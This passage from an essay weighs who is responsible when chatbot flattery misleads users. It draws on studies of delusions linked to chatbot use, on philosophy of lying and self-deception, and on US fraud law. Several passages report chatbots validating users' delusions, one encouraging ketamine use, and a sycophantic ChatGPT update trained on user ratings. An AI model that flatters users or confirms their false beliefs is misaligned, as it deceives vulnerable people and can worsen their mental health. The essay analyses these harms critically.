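Clinical records provide firmer evidence of individual cases, but they don't reliably show how common such cases are. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large number of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Such a review misses anyone who never saw a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist didn't write about chatbots.

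In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports (55%) described delusions, though they agreed only moderately about which ones did. In 47 of the 102, the person believed that the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Morrin and colleagues stress that because the reports came from people who contacted a support group about harm, they can't show how common such harm is.

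### Cause and prior vulnerability

In the same study, 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 6% mentioned psychosis. These figures don't show that most of those affected had been well, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among users who reported on themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% a psychotic disorder. Even these figures can't show how many had been well, because a first episode of psychosis can begin without any earlier diagnosis.

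Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic update and a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations both date from April. This timing suggests that the changes may have contributed, but it is inconclusive because more people were also using chatbots.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. A chatbot might trigger a delusion, amplify one that has already begun, or merely become its subject. People have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 paper, for example, described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

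These possibilities can overlap. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that users' vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' sycophancy and errors. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who worked with Moore, similarly says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

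Some apparent risk factors may be effects of the conversation. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice, according to Chandra and colleagues. Brooks was barely sleeping by the time his brother became worried. Drugs and lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis, but in these cases the chatbot may have encouraged both.

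Companies could learn more from the tests they already run. If signs of delusion became more common among users randomly given a more sycophantic version of ChatGPT than among other users, prior vulnerability alone could not explain the difference. Such a test would have to follow users for months, since the median length of chatbot use in Morrin and colleagues' reports was a year.

Neither a diagnosis nor a long transcript is enough to show that a user deceived herself, meaning that a desire or emotion distorted her judgement. A person whose illness makes her unable to weigh evidence may hold a false belief without wanting it to be true, and some persecutory delusions terrify the people who have them.

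## Who is responsible when the deceived helped

Arguments about deceived people often fail to separate three questions: whether they helped cause the deception, whether they are at fault for helping, and whether their fault reduces the deceiver's. Showing that a chatbot user deceived herself would answer the first question, but not whether she is to blame or whether the chatbot's developer is any less to blame.

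People can help cause their own misfortune without being at fault. Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* led to his stabbing, but an article from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre at DePauw University, argues that nobody should blame him for it. The article also says that some victims are at fault and that blaming a victim is not always wrong.

If a seller lies about a car's gearbox and the buyer turns down a mechanic's inspection because he dreads the result, the buyer is plausibly at fault too. That does not settle whether the seller's lie was any less wrong.

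### Whether a misled hearer shares the responsibility

Philosophers have mostly discussed the third question while asking whether misleading people is better than lying to them. Mary truthfully told John that Valentino had been ill, and John wrongly concluded that she had not seen Valentino. If John is responsible for his own conclusions, Mary may seem less responsible for his mistake than if she had lied.

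Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, traces the history of this argument. Alasdair MacIntyre attributed to Kant, among others, the view that people must assert only what they think is true, but that hearers are sometimes responsible for the false inferences they draw. In 1997, Jonathan Adler spelled out the underlying idea that hearers are fully responsible for what they infer because they are rational and autonomous, and that a liar leaves them less to infer than a misleader does.

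Adler's own argument for misleading is instead that people sometimes have a legitimate need to deceive, for example to protect their privacy or to be tactful. He thinks this need supports a convention that truthfulness matters more in what people say than in what they suggest.

The argument from shared responsibility assumes that the deceiver and the deceived divide a fixed total of responsibility. *Responsibility Pie*, a course handout on Joseph Ellin's version of the argument, makes this assumption explicit. Suppose a false belief involves 10 units of badness. If Mary misleads John, she might bear 7 units of responsibility and he 3. If she lies, she might bear 9 and he 1. Her share is smaller when she misleads him only because the two shares must add up to 10.

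We have little reason to think that responsibility comes in a fixed total to be divided among the people involved. When two people rob a bank together, having a partner doesn't halve either robber's guilt. Mary could bear 9 units of responsibility whether she lies or misleads, even if John bears 3 when he jumps to a conclusion.

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, makes a similar point about victims. She imagines one man who walks only through safe streets in daylight and another who wanders through dangerous areas at night with money hanging out of his pocket. Muggers beat and rob them both. Saul accepts that the reckless man bears some responsibility, but she holds that his mugging is no less bad and his mugger no less culpable.

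One might object that both muggers do the same thing, whereas lying and misleading are different acts. So Huete Rodríguez compares two ways of poisoning a guest at a tea party. The poisoner can hand Dr Watson a cup of poisoned tea, or she can give him an empty cup and leave a poisoned teapot and a bottle of water in front of him. In the second case Watson pours the tea himself, though he could have chosen the water. The poisoner is just as guilty, because she arranged things so that he would almost certainly pour the tea.

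Saul allows an exception for special settings such as a courtroom, where a speaker may be responsible only for what she asserts. A hearer can also reduce a deceiver's blame by putting pressure on the deceiver. King Lear's elder daughters had more excuse for exaggerating because he punished honesty, and employees who flatter a despotic boss have more excuse for the same reason. The excuse comes from the threat, so a gullible boss who threatened nobody would not give his employees one.

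### Whether the hearer did anything wrong

In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) doubts that John is responsible even for his share. John took Mary's remark as an answer because he assumed that she was cooperating, and Webber thinks that people in a conversation must assume this. So John's inference was not optional, and he resembles the careful man in daylight more than the reckless one.

Webber still thinks that lying is worse than misleading, but for a reason unrelated to the hearer's share of responsibility. Someone caught lying loses credibility in everything she communicates, while someone caught misleading loses it only in what she suggests, so others can still ask her a direct question. When the journalist Jeremy Paxman asked the British politician Michael Howard the same question twelve times within two minutes, Howard's refusal to answer made clear what he was hiding. Critics reply that people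 who discover that someone habitually misleads them may stop trusting her assertions too. Whoever is right, the common feeling that lies are worse doesn't show that misled hearers are partly to blame.

Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, gives another argument against the division of responsibility. If speakers were responsible only for what they state explicitly, they could escape responsibility for almost anything. A speaker who says "she took the money" has not explicitly stated who "she" is, or even that the remark is serious, so he could claim that he meant someone else or was joking.

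Leth proposes that speakers should answer for whatever their hearers have good reason to think they mean. In one story, Sherlock Holmes asks the detective Lestrade whether he is armed. Lestrade replies that as long as he has trousers he has a hip pocket, and as long as he has a hip pocket he has something in it. Suppose the pocket had contained only a beetle, and Lestrade had known this. His words would have been true, but Holmes could still complain of deception, because he had asked about a weapon just before a dangerous operation.

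The Kantian philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil treats the duty not to lie and the duty not to deceive as separate duties. This distinction is useful in the case of John and Mary. Mary kept the first duty but broke the second by getting John to draw an inference, so the fact that he drew it himself does not cancel the breach.

### What fraud law expects of a victim

Courts need a rule for victims who could have discovered the truth. American law distinguishes reasonable reliance, which is what a prudent person would have done, from justifiable reliance, which depends partly on the particular victim's knowledge and abilities.

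The US Supreme Court chose between these standards in *Field v. Mans* (1995), a bankruptcy case. The Fields had sold land on terms that let them demand immediate payment of the remaining debt if the property changed hands without their consent. Philip Mans, who had guaranteed the debt, had his company transfer the property without telling them. The next day he wrote to ask them to waive their right to immediate payment, without mentioning that the transfer had already happened. When he later went bankrupt, a lower court found that his letters were misleading but let him escape the debt because the Fields had not been prudent in relying on them. The Supreme Court held that the Fields needed to show only justifiable reliance, and sent the case back.

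It took this standard from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. According to the *Restatement*, a buyer who is told by the seller that some land has no mortgage may rely on this, even if he could learn otherwise by walking across the street to the registry. He may not rely on a statement if he knows it is false or if that is obvious to him. If a seller says a horse is sound and the buyer looks at it before buying, he can't recover his money if the horse plainly has only one eye. But a defect that any experienced horseman would spot might not be obvious to someone who has never owned a horse.

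A buyer normally has no duty to investigate unless he discovers something that should warn him he is being deceived. The law therefore treats an unsuspecting car buyer much better than one who hears the gearbox grind, guesses why and refuses an inspection. This legal distinction is close to the one between a victim's ordinary trust and complicity, though a buyer who missed a clear warning can lose his case even if he suspected nothing.

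The *Restatement* also says that a victim who justifiably relied on a fraudulent statement does not lose his claim because he was negligent. But if the speaker was merely careless about the truth, the victim's negligence can defeat his claim, although many states now reduce the damages instead.

These rules decide who bears a loss, so a seller may have done wrong even when a foolish buyer cannot recover his money. Criminal law separates the seller's guilt from the buyer's foolishness more fully. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court said that prosecutors charging someone under the federal fraud statutes do not have to prove that any victim justifiably relied on the lie. A swindler can therefore be guilty even if his intended victim saw through the lie or should have.

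### Whether self-deceivers have enough control

A self-deceiver is less clearly at fault than the buyer who refuses an inspection, because the buyer knows what he is doing and, on Mele's account, the self-deceiver usually does not.

Neil Levy argued in 2004 that if Mele's account is right, self-deceivers are typically not responsible. People are responsible only for what they can control, and they can't control a bias if they don't know it is operating. Levy then considers whether they could check their beliefs afterwards. Nobody can check every belief, so he looks at two kinds that might call for checking, those that matter morally and those the person doubts. He thinks neither helps much, as Galeotti explains in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers*, because almost any belief may turn out to matter morally later, and a self-deceiver may have no doubts.

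Levy's point about doubt has less force against Mele's later version of his account, which describes a person who consciously thinks there is a significant chance that her belief is false. Such a person has a reason to check. But Mele offers his conditions as sufficient for self-deception, not necessary, so other self-deceivers may have no doubts at all.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dana Nelkin answers Levy that even if the bias cannot respond to reasons, the question is whether the *person* could have recognised a reason to be careful and acted on it. She also thinks that self-deception comes from a desire to *believe* something, which is easier to guard against than the many other desires that could bias a person. Everyone wants their plans to be good, so Ines need not worry about wanting her business plan to be good. But if she notices that she wants to go on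 believing it is good, she has a reason to be careful.

Galeotti finds this unconvincing, because the desire distorts a person's thinking precisely when she can't control it. Galeotti thinks philosophers should stop looking for a moment when the person had control, because people routinely hold one another responsible for carelessness and forgetfulness, which nobody chooses. She draws on George Sher's criticism of the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing.

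On her alternative view, self-deceivers are responsible because the deception is their own doing, even though they did not intend it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, they typically have evidence that what they are doing is wrong or foolish, but fail to recognise it. They therefore fall below a standard that applies to them. When the self-deception ends, they can see this, and they feel regret and shame.

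Regret alone can't establish fault, since a driver who kills a child he could not have seen will also feel terrible. Galeotti's standard does more to establish it, but the standard needs a limit, because a person may have had no real chance of meeting it. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real. He should probably have asked someone else sooner, but he did much of what a careful person would do.

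People should also be more careful when more is at stake. Elizabeth Linehan argued that people ought to examine the beliefs they act on in proportion to the harm those actions might do to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who can't bear the thought that her husband is abusing their daughter, and so persuades herself that he isn't. Most people would blame her, even if she never meant to deceive herself. A man who refuses to apologise to a friend because a chatbot told him he was right has more reason to get a second opinion than Paul, who may overrate his novel for years with little harm to anyone else.

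This seems better than asking whether self-deceivers in general are responsible. Levy is right that some of them had no way of knowing, and Galeotti is right that lack of awareness doesn't excuse everyone.

### What makes someone an accomplice

A user who rewards flattery may affect other people's beliefs as well as her own. Calling her complicit in this means that she helps someone else commit a wrong, and philosophers disagree about how much complicity requires.

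Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a collective wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. On his view, each bomber crew that joined the raid on Dresden in 1945 was accountable for the city's destruction, although the city would have burned without that crew.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), base complicity on contribution. An accomplice voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrong, and she knows, or should know, that it does. Someone who never suspected anything but should have can therefore still be an accomplice. She need not share the wrongdoer's aim. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how important her contribution is and how far she shares the aim.

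On Kutz's view, most people who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button are not accomplices, because they want to rate an answer and don't think of themselves as joining in anything. Users who agreed to reward every compliment so that the next version would flatter everyone would be accomplices.

On Lepora and Goodin's view, the user's knowledge matters most. In the experiments on quarrels, many people thought the flattering chatbot was objective. A user who thinks so doesn't know that she is rewarding flattery. Even if she notices the flattery, she may not know that her click could help train a later model. The Reddit user who enjoyed affirmation and thought that all users shape ChatGPT together knew both things, at least roughly.

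Her contribution is harder to dismiss than it looks, because a tiny effect on each answer can add up when a product has so many users. Suppose a million people voted in the example where 55% of voters preferred the flattering answer and training led the model to flatter about 88% of the time. One more vote for flattery would add only about two flattering answers per million, but over a billion such questions it would add about 1,900. These numbers are invented, and real training is too noisy for anyone to trace an effect like this.

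The user also has easy alternatives. The greengrocer risked his post by leaving a slogan out of his window, but a user who suspects flattery can leave the button alone without penalty. If she knows what her click does, she has less excuse than he had.

It is odder to call her complicit in her *own* deception. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, the victim of an offence is generally not an accomplice to it. A man who pays a blackmailer knowingly helps the blackmail succeed, but nobody would charge him with it. A user who half-knows she is being flattered may be foolish, and she may owe it to herself to be more honest. But if she wrongs anyone else, she does so by making other people more likely to be flattered.

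### The developer's share

A developer controls how much users' clicks count. It also sees the combined results and can compare what people approve of with what is true, which most users can't do. It can test a new version for sycophancy and refuse to release it. A user sees one answer at a time and can't tell whether the chatbot praised many worse plans in the same words.

If a developer trained a chatbot to flatter people because flattery brought them back, and meant them to believe the praise, the developer would be deceiving them. Saul's argument would then apply directly, and the users' vanity would not excuse the developer.

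OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes carelessness instead, since the company released it without testing it for sycophancy. Fraud law suggests that a victim's own carelessness is more relevant in such a case, because neither side meant to cause the false belief. But OpenAI was better placed than its users to see the risk, because its staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch and users had no part in that discussion. It is also far from settled how courts would apply misrepresentation rules to a chatbot's praise, much of which is opinion.

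Someone who approves of an answer because she thinks it is accurate has asked for accuracy, so a developer whose product flatters her can't defend itself by saying it only gave her what she asked for. That defense would have some force if users had threatened the developer, as Lear threatened his daughters. Losing customers to a more flattering rival is a real pressure, but it doesn't excuse the developer, just as customers' liking for low prices doesn't excuse a shop that sells spoiled food.

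### For and against blaming users

The case for holding users partly responsible is strongest for those who know what they are doing. A user may have recognised ChatGPT's flattery and read that ratings help to train it, yet still rely on its verdicts about her friends, give each compliment a thumbs-up and ignore the frank answers it sometimes gives. She could stop at any time, and if enough users act as she does, other people will get worse advice. Saying that she bears no responsibility would treat her as less capable than she is.

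There is also a practical reason to consider users' part in the deception. Narwane and colleagues think that users who play a part may be able to stop, and Osler's idea that people can hallucinate *with* a chatbot suggests the same. But this concerns what users could do in future, and it can be discussed without blaming them for the deception, just as a doctor can ask a patient to exercise more without blaming her for her illness.

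The charge of complicity is unfair to most users because it attributes to everyone what only a few knew. People click a thumbs-up button to show that they like an answer, and many would probably vote differently if they were asked how a chatbot should treat strangers. Some of those who value a chatbot's praise most are lonely or in distress, and are the least able to step back from it. Blaming users also gives them less reason to report what happened to them, and much of what researchers know about delusions and chatbots comes from such voluntary reports.

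Developers could make the charge against users fairer by telling them what their votes do. Suppose the button were labelled "Your rating may change how the chatbot answers other people", and the company published how much weight it gave to such ratings. A user who then rewarded an answer she knew to be flattery would bear much more responsibility. The company's responsibility would hardly shrink, since it would still choose the weight.
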